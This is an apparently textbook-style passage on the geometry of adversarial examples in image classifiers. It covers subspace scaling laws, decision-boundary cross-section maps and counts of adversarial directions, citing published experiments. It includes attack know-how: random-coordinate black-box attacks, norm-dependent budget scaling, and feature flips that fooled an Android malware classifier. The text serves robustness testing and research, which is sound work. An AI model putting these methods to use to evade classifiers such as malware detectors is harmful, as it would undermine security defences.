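Fawzi and colleagues also tested the law directly on LeNet, a small convolutional network for MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 images, and on VGG-F and VGG-19, two larger convolutional networks for ImageNet photographs. They used 1,000 images for each network and drew a new random subspace for each image. They searched for the shortest harmful perturbation in the subspace and in the whole space, divided the first length by the second, and then divided the result by √(d/m). A final value of 1 means perfect agreement with the law. The table gives averages and standard deviations.

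| Network and images | m = d/4 | m = d/16 | m = d/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

The averages stay within 10% of the prediction, which is surprisingly close for a formula derived from a linear classifier. The larger spread on MNIST isn't evidence against the formula, because a hundredth of 784 dimensions is only about eight, and with eight random directions even a flat boundary would produce a spread of about 0.33. For ImageNet, m is about 1,500, so chance would account for a spread of only 0.02. The rest may come from curvature or from imperfect searches, since both lengths are only the shortest the search found.

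Good agreement with the law doesn't prove that the boundaries meet the curvature condition, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. A boundary could bend sharply in a few directions that a random subspace barely overlaps, and still follow the law. The experiment also goes no lower than m = d/100, where the predicted factor is 10. For a single random direction in an ImageNet photograph, the factor is 388, so the claim about pure noise extends the law well beyond the tested range.

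### A search over one per cent of the dimensions

A search confined to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the worst-case one. For the CIFAR-10 image with r = 0.1, that length is 1.0, which changes each colour value by an average of about 4.6 levels on the 8-bit scale. At that length, a search over combinations of 31 random directions should succeed about half the time, while random noise crosses a flat boundary once in 67 million draws.

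The advantage comes entirely from searching. A vector drawn at random from a random subspace is a random vector in the whole space, so restricting noise to 31 random directions doesn't make it more likely to cross the boundary.

Fawzi and colleagues illustrated the difference with a photograph of a cauliflower, which they altered until VGG-F classified it as an artichoke. The random noise needed for this was clearly visible. A perturbation from a ten-dimensional random subspace was much less noticeable, although the law predicts that it must be over 120 times longer than the worst-case perturbation. They also found a combination of shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" that changed the network's classification to "pineapple" without visibly changing the picture. They used about one such pattern for every 228 dimensions. These patterns don't span a random subspace,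 so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them.

This also helps attackers who can see only a model's outputs, because they can test a few directions instead of estimating the whole gradient. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) cites an attack on ImageNet that changed as few as 1,665 randomly selected coordinates, about 1.1% of the total, and succeeded more than 98.6% of the time.

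Dohmatob and colleagues explain such results through the gradient of the classifier's score. If a gradient of length 1 in d dimensions is projected onto a random k-dimensional subspace, the projection has length at least √(k/d) − t with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−t²d/2). With 1,505 of 150,528 dimensions, √(k/d) is 0.1, and the chance that the projection is shorter than 0.08 is below one in a trillion. If the gradient is also large enough and changes little along the path, following its projection leads to the boundary. They use this to prove lower bounds on the share of images that an attacker can get misclassified using only perturbations in a given subspace.

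### The exponent for other norms

The factor of ten applies to L2 length. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, studied how the law changes when the tester measures the budget ε in another norm. They write V for the subspace open to the attacker and X for the whole input space, and found that attack success depends on a single combination of budget and dimension,

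ε · (dim V / dim X)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The number p specifies which norm measures the budget. The Lp norm raises each entry's magnitude to the pth power, adds the results, and takes the pth root, so p = 2 gives ordinary length, and the max norm is the limit as p goes to infinity. Given p, the equation determines q. For L2, q is 2 and the exponent is ½, which gives the same square root that Fawzi and colleagues found. For the max norm, q is 1 and the exponent is 1.

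The q comes from the linear case, where a perturbation of Lp size ε can shift the classifier's score by at most ε times the Lq norm of the weights. Under a max-norm limit, this maximum is ε times the sum of the weights' magnitudes, and the fast gradient sign method achieves it. If the attacker may change only a random 1% of the inputs, about 1% of this sum remains, so ε must be about 100 times larger to produce the same shift. Under an L2 limit, the sum is replaced by the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which falls only to about a tenth, so ε needs to be only about ten times larger.

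The factors of 100 and ten describe the same perturbation. Changing 1% of the values by 100 times as much each gives a vector only ten times as long in L2 as changing every value, because the other 99% of its entries are zero.

Godfrey and colleagues tested the rule on a small convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet9 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 for ImageNet. ResNets are convolutional networks with shortcuts that let signals skip layers. In most experiments, the attacker could change only a random subset of the input values, chosen anew for each image. The attack took 16 gradient steps and scaled the perturbation back whenever it exceeded the budget. Standard step sizes sometimes left the perturbation well short of the budget, which would have distorted the comparison, so the researchers derived larger ones.

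The curves of success rate against ε for different subspace dimensions were far apart. Multiplying ε by the predicted power of dim V/dim X made them nearly coincide for L2 and max-norm budgets. On MNIST, subspaces in fully random orientations gave similar results for L2. Success dropped noticeably only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions. That threshold depends on the budgets, because under the rule a large enough ε can compensate for a small subspace.

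The rule predicts how the curves relate to one another but not their shape, so a tester still has to measure the success rate for an attacker with access to all inputs. The tester can then estimate the rate for an attacker with access to only some of them. For an attacker who controls 50 of 500 inputs, the tester would look up the full-access success rate at 0.32ε for an L2 budget, or at 0.1ε for a max-norm budget.

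The rule breaks down at p = 1, where the budget limits the sum of all changes. The exponent is then zero, so the number of available inputs should not matter. In a linear model, the best attack puts the whole budget on the input with the largest weight, and a random subset usually contains a weight nearly as large. On MNIST, the curves converged when the attacker controlled a substantial share of the inputs, but not when the subset was very small. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, success even fell at the largest budgets, which suggests that the attack was working badly.

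### Where the argument weakens

Sutton and colleagues tested noise on real classifiers, and their results can be compared with the crossing formula. They used a gradient-based attack to find an adversarial perturbation for each image. Then they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball with a radius of up to ten times the attack's length and recorded whether any changed the answer. For the smaller images, they trained a separate network for each pair of classes and reported the median result. The last column gives the share of images the flat-boundary formula would predict if the attack's length equalled r.

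| Test images | d | Misclassified at least once, noise up to 10× attack | Flat-boundary prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 57% | over 99% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 36% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 41% | 0.003% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 2.5% | practically 0 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 1.4% | practically 0 |

The main claim still holds, since even 2,000 draws of very long noise missed the weakness in most of the larger images. But the predicted numbers are far too low, partly because an attack's length is only an upper limit on the true distance r, and the formula is extremely sensitive to r. For CIFAR-10, true distances about 1.6 times shorter than the attacks would account for the measured share. For the few affected ImageNet images, the true distances would have to be more than ten times shorter, so curvature may also contribute there.

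Imperfect attacks cannot explain the Fashion MNIST result, because a smaller r would raise the prediction further. Either the boundary must bend away from many of these images, or the region of wrong answers must end before most of the noise reaches it.

Ignoring curvature can make the estimated crossing rate too high or too low, because noise moves the image so far sideways. Suppose the boundary curves gently around the image in every direction, with a radius of 50r, five times the length of the noise. Noise of length 10r moves the image about 10r to the side, where the boundary is closer by (10r)²/(2 × 50r), or r. Nearly half of all such noise vectors would then cross, and with a slightly smaller radius nearly all would. If the boundary curved away from the image equally strongly, almost none would.

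The effect of curvature on random noise depends on the average curvature over all directions. Fifty strongly curved directions out of 3,072 contain less than 2% of the noise's squared length, so their curvature has little effect on whether the noise crosses the boundary. Paiton and colleagues measured curvature at boundary points of CIFAR-10 networks and found both positive and negative values at every point, which partly cancel in the average. The boundary was considerably more curved within subspaces built from adversarial perturbations than within random ones. This helps explain why a formula derived for flat boundaries can work in random subspaces even when the boundary is curved. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter, so the formula may be more accurate for networks trained that way.

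Very long noise pushes many colour values outside the permitted range, and clipping them changes the noise's length and direction. Such noise can also reach boundaries with classes that are too far away to matter for an attack, so a formula with a single r leaves out some errors.

Noise can also cause errors often if the data lie very close to the boundary. Sutton and colleagues constructed an example in which two classes fill the two halves of a ball and the boundary runs between the flat faces. In high dimensions, nearly all the points in a half-ball are close to its flat face, typically at about 1/√d of the radius. Noise as long as the radius moves a point towards the boundary by a similar amount, so the point crosses in about a quarter of draws, however large d is. If a gap of fixed width separates the halves, the probability of crossing again falls exponentially with d. Both cases fit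 the crossing formula, because without the gap the noise is about √d times longer than the typical worst-case distance.

With few inputs, noise often crosses a nearby boundary, as it did with the tilted boundary in two dimensions. Noise of length 2r crosses a flat boundary in 33% of draws in two dimensions, 25% in three and 6% in ten. With 100 inputs, it crosses in fewer than one in ten million draws. An ordinary noise test may therefore detect the weakness in a model that uses only a handful of sensor readings.

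Fawzi and Godfrey and their colleagues tested the subspace law only on convolutional networks for images. No tests on transformers, the architecture behind most current language models and many image models, appear to have been published. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) covers some newer systems, including CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text. It measures the dimension of the set of images that a model confidently assigns to a class. This dimension was orders of magnitude higher than that of the natural images people assign to the class. The paper uses a simplified model to connect this excess to adversarial weakness. The connection fits the idea that a larger set of directions brings errors closer, but the paper doesn't test the square-root law.

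## Maps of the classifier along adversarial and random directions

To see part of a decision boundary in 3,072 dimensions, researchers take a flat slice through the input space and colour each point by the class the classifier assigns it. This cross-section map lets them check whether the boundary near an image looks flat, as the crossing formula assumes. Each point on the map represents exactly one image. Paiton and colleagues point out that a projection, the other common way to draw high-dimensional data, can put images that are far apart at the same point because it squeezes the whole space onto the page.

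### How to draw a cross-section map

1. Attack a correctly classified image x and divide the resulting perturbation by its length. This gives a vector u of length 1.
2. Draw a random vector v, subtract the part of it that lies along u, which is (v·u)u, and divide the rest by its length. This gives a vector w, also of length 1, at right angles to u.
3. For each point (a, b) on a grid, compute the image x + a·u + b·w.
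4. Classify all these images and colour each grid point by the predicted class.

The original image is at the centre of the map. Because u and w are perpendicular and have length 1, the distance between two points on the map equals the L2 distance between the images they represent. A second attack direction can replace v, or both axes can be random. Testers can also colour the grid by the loss, which helps them detect gradient masking, where a model's gradients no longer point towards inputs it misclassifies.

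The method goes back to David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow's chapter "Adversarial perturbations of deep neural networks" (2016) in *Perturbations, Optimization, and Statistics*, edited by Tamir Hazan, George Papandreou and Daniel Tarlow. According to *DeepAdversaries* (2021), a study of galaxy classifiers, Warde-Farley and Goodfellow put the adversarial direction on the horizontal axis and a perpendicular direction on the vertical axis. The maps are also called church window plots because their patches of colour resemble stained glass.

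In *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, a guest lecture at Berkeley in October 2016, Goodfellow presented maps that he, Warde-Farley and Nicolas Papernot had made along both adversarial and random directions. He wrote "Adversarial examples are not noise" on the slide showing the maps along random directions.

Later researchers have changed the axes. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses the loss gradient averaged over ten noisy copies of the image as one axis, and the part of the image's own gradient perpendicular to that average as the other. Each map has 41 × 41 points, so it takes 1,681 classifications. To find networks trained to respond to a hidden trigger, *Model X-ray* (2024) maps the plane that passes through three images.

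### Class scores along a line

The one-dimensional version needs only the attack direction, u. The tester moves the image along u in small steps and plots the network's score for each class against the distance. Goodfellow and colleagues made such a plot for a digit moved along the sign direction, and Goodfellow's lecture has a slide headed "Nearly Linear Responses in Practice".

These plots show the classifier's scores before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. With two classes, a score gap of 5 gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives it 99.995%. A steadily rising score would therefore look like a sudden jump on a plot of probabilities.

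Published probabilities can be converted back into score gaps to check how close to linearly the gap changes with distance. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, drew many slices through one CIFAR-10 test image. The network gave the correct class a probability of 99.9995% on the original image. A many-step gradient attack found an error at a distance of 0.12, where the network gave the wrong class a probability of 61.4%. Moving another 0.07 in the same direction raised this to 99%.

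When only the two leading classes are compared, the wrong class starts 12.2 points behind, is 0.5 points ahead at the attacked image and ends 4.6 points ahead. The gap changes by about 105 points per unit of distance up to the attacked image and by about 59 beyond it, so the change is steep throughout but only roughly linear. The wrong class keeps gaining after the boundary, so a slightly longer perturbation would have made the network more confident in its error.

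A line can cross between correct and wrong answers more than once. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, moved an ImageNet photograph along the loss gradient of one network, VGG-16, and recorded whether another, ResNet-152, still classified it correctly. The answers soon became wrong, then correct, wrong, correct and finally wrong. This wasn't ResNet-152's own attack direction, since the gradient came from VGG-16, but repeated crossings make distances along a line harder to measure. A binary search, which keeps halving the interval between a correct and a wrong answer, will find a crossing but not necessarily the nearest one. Liu and colleagues therefore checked the line at small, regular steps.

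### What a flat boundary would look like

A map's appearance depends heavily on its axes, even if the boundary is flat. If a flat boundary lies 0.12 from a CIFAR-10 image and one axis follows the shortest path to it, the boundary appears as a straight line crossing that axis at 0.12. Any second axis perpendicular to the first gives the same picture, because it runs parallel to the boundary.

The boundary line would look almost the same even if the attack direction were far from the shortest path to an error. If it were 60° off, the boundary would cross the attack axis at 0.24, twice the shortest distance. But the line would typically tilt by only about 2°, because a random second axis has almost no component along the shortest path. A boundary that crosses the attack axis at right angles is therefore no evidence that the attack found the nearest error.

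When both axes of a map are attack directions, a flat boundary that crosses both runs diagonally between them. If it crosses each axis at a distance of 1 from the original image, its nearest point is about 0.71 away. But if the first direction is the shortest path to a flat boundary, moving in a perpendicular direction never reaches that boundary. So when an attack also succeeds along a second, perpendicular direction, either the first attack missed the shortest path, the boundary bends, or another class lies in that direction.

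With two random directions, the map will probably be a single colour. In the flat-boundary model, the chance that the boundary comes within a distance L of the centre is about

exp(−d r² / (2L²)),

because the squared length of the shortest-path direction's projection onto a random plane follows, for large d, an exponential distribution with mean 2/d. For a CIFAR-10 image, a map that extends to ten times the worst-case distance r would include the boundary about once in five million tries. At 20r, the chance is 2%, and it reaches one half only at 47r. For a boundary at 0.12, that is a distance of 5.6.

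A map can even pass through known errors and still look safe. Ford and colleagues mapped a slice through the original image and two errors that they had found with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.05, which has a typical length of 2.77. Both errors were very close to the boundary. In that slice, the boundary seemed to stay well away from the original image, although they had found an error only 0.12 away with an attack. The flat-boundary model explains this. The two noise vectors are almost perpendicular, and the boundary runs close to the line joining their end points. That line is 2.77/√2, or about 1.96, from the original image, about 16 times as far away as the error found by the attack.

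### Maps of trained networks

Ford and colleagues also drew slices through three points: an original image, an error found with noise and an error found with an attack aimed at a particular class. For both a CIFAR-10 image and an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the two errors lay in one connected region, roughly a half-plane with a nearly straight edge. The CIFAR-10 attack succeeded at a distance of 0.159 from the original, while the typical noise vector was 14 times as long, at 2.22.

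These maps can be compared with the crossing formula, Q(r/σ), by using the error rate under noise to predict the distance to the boundary. For the panda, 0.1% of noise vectors with σ = 0.08 made the network answer "miniature poodle", which predicts a boundary at 0.246. The attack found that class at 0.189. For the CIFAR-10 image, Ford and colleagues report an error rate of 0.21% at σ = 0.04 and a predicted distance of 0.081. The formula gives 0.115 for that rate, and 0.081 would correspond to a rate of 2.1%, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint. Either way, the prediction is within a factor of two of the attack's distance.

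The slices don't all look alike. In one of them, the attack and the noise led to different wrong classes, so the two errors lie in regions of different colours.

Fawzi and colleagues plotted the boundaries of three classifiers, each around a randomly chosen test image, in the plane spanned by the worst-case perturbation and a random direction. They scaled both axes so that 1 is the length of the worst-case perturbation, the shortest one their search found. The boundaries were nearly straight except at the corners where the boundaries of two different wrong classes meet.

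Liu and colleagues mapped a wider area. They started from a photograph of an anemone fish and used the loss gradient of VGG-16 and a random direction perpendicular to it as axes. For each of five ImageNet networks, they coloured this same plane by the labels the network predicted. In every map, the correct labels fill a closed region around the centre. This region is narrower along the gradient than along the random axis, as the flat-boundary model would suggest, but a single flat boundary could not enclose it.

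Moving the photograph backwards along the gradient direction at first makes the correct class more probable, as expected, but this path leaves the correct region much sooner than a path along the random axis. Liu and colleagues attribute this to nonlinearity, which changes the gradient's direction far from the original image, so that continuing along the original path no longer makes the correct class more probable.

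In the plane, each network predicted between 9 and 21 of the 1,000 possible classes, leaving at least 979 that an attack confined to the plane cannot produce. Liu and colleagues use this to explain why one-step gradient attacks rarely produce a wrong class chosen in advance. In another plane, which they aligned with a successful attack towards a chosen class, that class filled a closed region for each network, so an attack of this kind can fail by moving too far.

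To choose their maps, Paiton and colleagues (2026) sampled random directions within the space spanned by several attack directions and measured the distance to the boundary along each. They drew the plane containing the farthest boundary point and one of the attack directions. For each image, they selected the case in which the boundary was most uneven. Even in many of these extreme cases, the distance changed smoothly between the axes. Less often, the boundary bulged far outwards between two directions in which it was close.

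### Broad regions and scattered pockets

If the edge of the error region runs nearly straight across the attack axis, the image can move a long way in a direction unrelated to the attack, and the same small step along the attack axis will still produce an error. A tiny pocket of errors would instead appear on the map as a small spot of the wrong colour.

A single map covers only one sideways direction, so the tester should draw more maps with new random axes. If the edge runs straight across in ten out of ten independent maps, the tester can be 95% confident that it does so for at least 74% of random sideways directions around that image.

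Maps provide stronger evidence that error regions are connected than that they are separate. If two errors lie in the same region of a slice, a path of errors also joins them in the full input space, provided the grid is fine enough to rule out breaks. Two regions that look separate in a slice may still join outside it, just as the fingers of a glove look separate in a cut above the palm. In the map of VGG-16, Liu and colleagues found a small hole of wrong answers inside the correct region, which did not appear for the other four networks. The hole could be an isolated pocket or the tip of a much larger region.

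The best evidence against pockets in these experiments is that the network still misclassified an average of many errors that Ford and colleagues had found with noise around the same CIFAR-10 image. The average was only 0.33 from the original, compared with about 2.77 for a single noisy image. If the errors had been in unrelated pockets scattered in all directions, averaging should have cancelled their differences from the original and led back to a correct answer. With a flat boundary, every noise error must reach at least 0.12 along the shortest path to the boundary. Averaging preserves this shared part and mostly cancels the rest.

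The result concerns one image and one network, and errors in the average could have another cause. But it suggests that a noise test and an attack can find errors in the same region.

### Why a picture of the perturbation misleads

Articles on adversarial examples often show the perturbation, amplified to make it visible. It usually looks like coloured static, so readers can easily conclude that the network is sensitive to noise.

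The pattern is harmful because of how its entries line up with the loss gradient, which a viewer can't see. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with weights of equal magnitude, a pattern with random signs had almost none of the attack's effect. Reversing only one in ten of the attack's signs preserves about 80% of its effect. A viewer could hardly tell the original attack and these two patterns apart.

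A perturbation's size, like its texture, is a poor guide to how it affects a picture's class. Goodfellow's lecture compares three perturbations, each with an L2 length of 3.96. One changes the picture's true class, another is random and leaves the class unchanged, and the third turns the picture into something that belongs to no class.

That example also matters for reading maps, because their colours show the classifier's answers and not the true classes. Far enough from the centre, an image may really belong to another class or to none, so a change of colour there may not be an error. Testers should mark the perturbation budget on the map and look at some images near its edge.

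### What a map can hide

A two-dimensional slice leaves out 3,070 of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, so the nearest error may lie outside it. The panda's map contains the "miniature poodle" error at 0.189, but the nearest known error lies outside the map at 0.024, about an eighth of the distance. An attack that accepted any wrong class found this error, an image classified as "indri", a kind of lemur.

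The choice of scale can make a curved boundary look flat. The earlier example of a boundary that curves around the image with a radius of 50r shifts by r between the middle and the edge of a map that extends 10r in each direction. That shift is 5% of the map's width. If the attack axis extends 100r each way and the page stays the same size, the shift shrinks to 0.5% of the width, and the boundary looks straight. If the attack axis extends only 2r each way, the shift fills a quarter of the width and looks large.

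A boundary that looks almost straight in a plot can still make the flat-boundary prediction badly wrong. If the boundary bends this much in every direction, nearly half of all noise vectors of length 10r cross it. Fawzi and colleagues warn that the two axes of their plots have different ranges, and that one boundary looks more curved than the others because its horizontal axis covers a much smaller range.

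Maps that stretch each axis to run from −1 to 1 have a related problem. *DeepAdversaries* notes that they are difficult to compare across images, because the same distance on the map can represent different amounts of change.

Part of the plane usually lies outside the permitted range of colour values. Paiton and colleagues shade these areas, while the retina study clips the values to between 0 and 1. Clipping keeps every input valid but moves the clipped images off the plane, so distances on the map are wrong near its edges. The affected area can be large. When Paiton and colleagues searched for the boundary of the ordinarily trained network along random combinations of attack directions, up to 60% of the directions left the permitted range before reaching the boundary.

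A coarse grid can also miss small regions. With 41 points from −2 to 2, neighbouring points are 0.1 apart, which is nearly the distance from Ford and colleagues' image to its nearest known error.

Finally, authors can draw thousands of maps and may publish the clearest ones. Ford and colleagues include an exception among theirs, and Fawzi and colleagues chose their images at random, but three or four maps are too few to establish how common a pattern is.

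### Numbers to report with a map

A map should come with enough numbers for the reader to judge its scale and how typical it is. It should report the image's distance to the boundary along the attack axis, the norm used, and the distance to the nearest error found by any attack, including attacks outside the plane. It should also give the typical length of the noise, σ√d, so that the reader can see how far outside the map a noise test takes place. On a CIFAR-10 map that extends 0.5 from the centre, noise with σ = 0.05 would typically land more than five times as far from the centre as the map's edge.

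The caption should also state the attack used, the range of each axis, the grid spacing, and how values outside the permitted range were handled. If one axis is a random direction, the tester should sample it again several times and report how much the boundary's position and angle vary.

To support a claim about a model rather than a single image, the tester has to repeat the measurement on many randomly chosen images. Ford and colleagues do this for the distance to the nearest error, reporting the median and interquartile range for groups of 50 images. A tester could do the same for the shape of the boundary, for example by reporting the share of images for which the boundary's position on the attack axis changes by less than 10% when the image moves sideways by ten times the worst-case distance.

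## How many adversarial directions surround a single input

A cross-section map covers only two directions at a time, so it can't show how many directions around an image are harmful. If every distinct direction counts, the number is infinite, because tilting a harmful perturbation very slightly usually gives another harmful one. It is more useful to count how many harmful perturbations can all be at right angles to one another. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) developed a method for doing this in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. Their best-known estimate is a space of about 25 dimensions, but it depends heavily on the perturbation budget.

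### Dividing up the gradient

Suppose a network's answer changes once the loss has risen by γ. To first order, a perturbation of length ε raises the loss by εα‖g‖, where g is the loss gradient and α is the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and g. The perturbation therefore needs an alignment of at least

α = γ / (ε‖g‖).

The number of directions shrinks as γ grows and increases with the budget, since a longer perturbation can still work with a worse alignment. Tramèr and colleagues print this fraction inverted and describe both relationships in reverse.

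Pythagoras' theorem limits how many directions can have this alignment while being perpendicular to each other. The squared cosines of their angles with g add up to at most 1. If each squared cosine is at least α², there can be at most 1/α² such directions, and never more than d.

To reach this limit, Tramèr and colleagues take k perpendicular axes and rotate them until g makes the same angle with each. In three dimensions, g then lies along the diagonal of a cube, at 54.7° to each of the three edges that meet at its corner. The angle is 78.5° with 25 axes and 84.3° with 100.

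The real loss isn't linear, and the attacker doesn't know γ in advance. Tramèr and colleagues therefore build a set of perturbations for each of several values of γ, classify the altered images, and keep the set that causes the most errors. They count only the perturbations that fool the network.

Another method is to find the best perturbation first and then the best one at right angles to it. On MNIST digits, this found an average of 1.00 directions per image, compared with 44.28 for the gradient method. It fails because a perturbation along the gradient accounts for the whole sum of squared cosines, so every direction perpendicular to it has zero alignment with the gradient. A search restricted to the area around the image where the network is exactly linear found 2.58 directions.

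### The budget determines the count

A perturbation of length ε reaches a flat boundary at distance r only if the cosine of its angle with the shortest path to the boundary is at least r/ε. The largest number of mutually perpendicular perturbations of this length that can reach the boundary is therefore (ε/r)², rounded down.

| Budget as a multiple of r | Perpendicular directions | Angle to the shortest path |
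|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0° |
| 2 | 4 | 60° |
| 5 | 25 | 78.5° |
| 10 | 100 | 84.3° |

The claim that an image has 25 adversarial dimensions is therefore incomplete without the perturbation budget. In the flat-boundary model, all 25 perturbations reach the boundary only because each moves the image by r along the same shortest path to it, so the count does not mean that the classifier has 25 separate weaknesses.

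In trained networks, too, a few directions can account for most of the adversarial effect. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) describes a seven-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional input space, built from the directions the network responds to most strongly. Deleting the part of each adversarial perturbation that lay in this subspace removed about two thirds of its effect, while deleting the part in a random seven-dimensional subspace made almost no difference.

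An image also has boundaries with several wrong classes, and these can add directions. If nine flat boundaries were equally far from the image and the shortest paths to them were perpendicular to each other, the maximum would be nine times as high. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that a perturbation aimed at a chosen class needs to be only slightly larger than one that can lead to any wrong class, and that the difference shrinks as images get larger. The method of Tramèr and colleagues follows a single gradient, so it may miss many of these additional directions.

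### The counts for digits and malware

On MNIST, with an L2 budget of 5, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44.28 perpendicular adversarial perturbations per digit for a fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from all units of the previous layer. The most vulnerable digits had over 200. Of the 44.28, an average of 25 also fooled a second network, and this is the familiar figure. For a convolutional network, the average number of perpendicular adversarial perturbations was 15.18.

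A perturbation of length 5 has a root-mean-square change of 0.18 per pixel, about three times the size of the perturbations Szegedy and colleagues needed for their digits. Under the flat-boundary model, halving the maximum length would reduce the number of directions from 44 to 11.

The measured count is higher than typical distances would suggest. For a similar fully connected network, Tramèr and colleagues report an average distance of 1.64 to the boundary in the adversarial direction, which would give a count of only about (5/1.64)², or 9. Averaging explains some of the gap, because the digits closest to the boundary contribute far more directions than the others. If half the digits were at a distance of 0.54 and half at 2.74, the average distance would still be 1.64, but the average count would be about 44. The two networks also differ, and the gradient direction is not always the shortest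 path to the boundary.

Clipping may also have inflated the count. Paiton and colleagues point out that Tramèr and colleagues clipped the altered images to the permitted range of pixel values before classifying them, which changes the angles between the perturbations. In 100 test images, Paiton and colleagues found no pair of perturbations that was still exactly perpendicular after clipping. They conclude that the counts rest on ill-defined subspaces.

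Exact right angles are a strict criterion, but on MNIST clipping can greatly distort the angles between perturbations. Most pixels in a digit image are black, and clipping removes negative changes to black pixels but keeps positive ones. Two clipped perturbations therefore tend to have the same sign wherever both are nonzero. On a purely black and white image, clipping two independent random perturbations reduces the typical angle between them from 90° to about 71°.

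Perturbations at 71° to one another can span as many dimensions as perpendicular ones. But when perturbations aren't perpendicular, we learn little about the model from the number of dimensions they span. An attacker could span the entire 784-dimensional input space with 784 slightly different versions of one harmful perturbation.

Tramèr and colleagues avoided this problem in a malware experiment using DREBIN, a collection of Android programs. They described each program with 1,000 yes-or-no features, ranked the features by their influence on a network's answer, and divided the most influential ones into separate groups of at most ten. Because no feature belongs to two groups, flipping different groups gives perpendicular perturbations.

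For 89% of the programs, flipping at least one of these groups fooled the network, and the average number of successful groups was 42. Flipping ten randomly chosen features did not raise the error rate. Tramèr and colleagues did not check whether the altered programs would still work, so some of these perturbations may not be usable attacks. But the results show that dozens of separate changes can fool a model, and that a test using random changes of the same size can miss them.

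### Noise inside the right subspace

Tramèr and colleagues also drew random perturbations of length 5 from the space spanned by the perpendicular adversarial perturbations they had found on MNIST. The random perturbations fooled the fully connected network 99% of the time and the convolutional one 80% of the time. Noise can therefore be an effective attack if the attacker confines it to a subspace spanned by adversarial perturbations.

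The 99% is hard to interpret because Tramèr and colleagues don't specify how they made the draws. If they added the perpendicular perturbations with random positive weights, every draw should cross a flat boundary. Such a mixture of 44 directions typically has a cosine of about 0.8 with the shortest path to the boundary, so it resembles an ordinary gradient attack.

If the draws could also subtract perturbations, the flat-boundary model would predict that only about 16% of them cross the boundary. A 99% success rate would then mean that the boundary bends around the image within this space.

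Even 16% would be far above the rate for ordinary noise. If steps of equal length along 44 perpendicular directions in a 784-dimensional input space each just reach a flat boundary, noise of that length drawn from the whole space crosses it about once in 80,000 draws.

The term "adversarial subspace" is slightly misleading. A subspace contains the opposite of every vector in it, but the opposite of a perturbation that crosses a flat boundary leads away from that boundary. The harmful perturbations form a cone inside the subspace.

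### The region beyond the boundary

The number of perpendicular perturbations describes how an attacker can leave the correct region, but not the size of the region on the other side. Alessandro Salvatore, Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli studied such regions in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, a March 2026 preprint. For each class, they consider all the inputs that a network assigns to that class with a probability above 90%.

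To sample this region, they start with an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient that raises the class's probability. They clip the values to the permitted range after each step and stop once the probability exceeds 90%. They then estimate the dimension of the resulting set of images in two ways.

The participation ratio uses principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much a collection of images varies along them. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along these directions, the participation ratio is

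(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the result is k. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18, or 2 rather than 3, because most of the variation is in one direction.

The two-nearest-neighbour method compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, a fraction t⁻ᵈ of the samples have a second neighbour more than t times as far away as the nearest. For t = 2, that is a quarter of the samples in two dimensions, but only about one in a million in 20 dimensions. The estimate is the d that best fits the observed distances. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with d, and with too few samples the estimate is too low. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the estimates were still rising at a million samples.

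Neighbour-based measures also depend on how the samples were made. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tested a detector that uses a related measure inside the network. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 89% of the adversarial examples from one attack at the attack's lowest confidence setting, but only 43% at a higher one.

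The table gives Salvatore and colleagues' estimates for three models without adversarial training. CLIP has no fixed classes, so for that model they sampled images that closely matched a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom".

| Model and images | Input dimensions | Participation ratio, model's region | Participation ratio, natural images | Two-neighbour estimate, model's region | Two-neighbour estimate, natural images |
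|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |
| CLIP, rooms and buildings | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

The sampled images look like noise. CLIP's regions had practically the same dimension for real descriptions as for a string of random letters.

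The participation ratios are less surprising given that the searches started from noise. A million images of pure uniform noise would give about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and 131,000 for ImageNet, because a finite sample slightly lowers the ratio. The values for the two standard classifiers are almost the same, so the search must have barely changed the noise before the network became confident. This is strong evidence that confident answers for every class lie very close to almost any noise image. It doesn't establish what searches from other starting points, such as photographs, would find.

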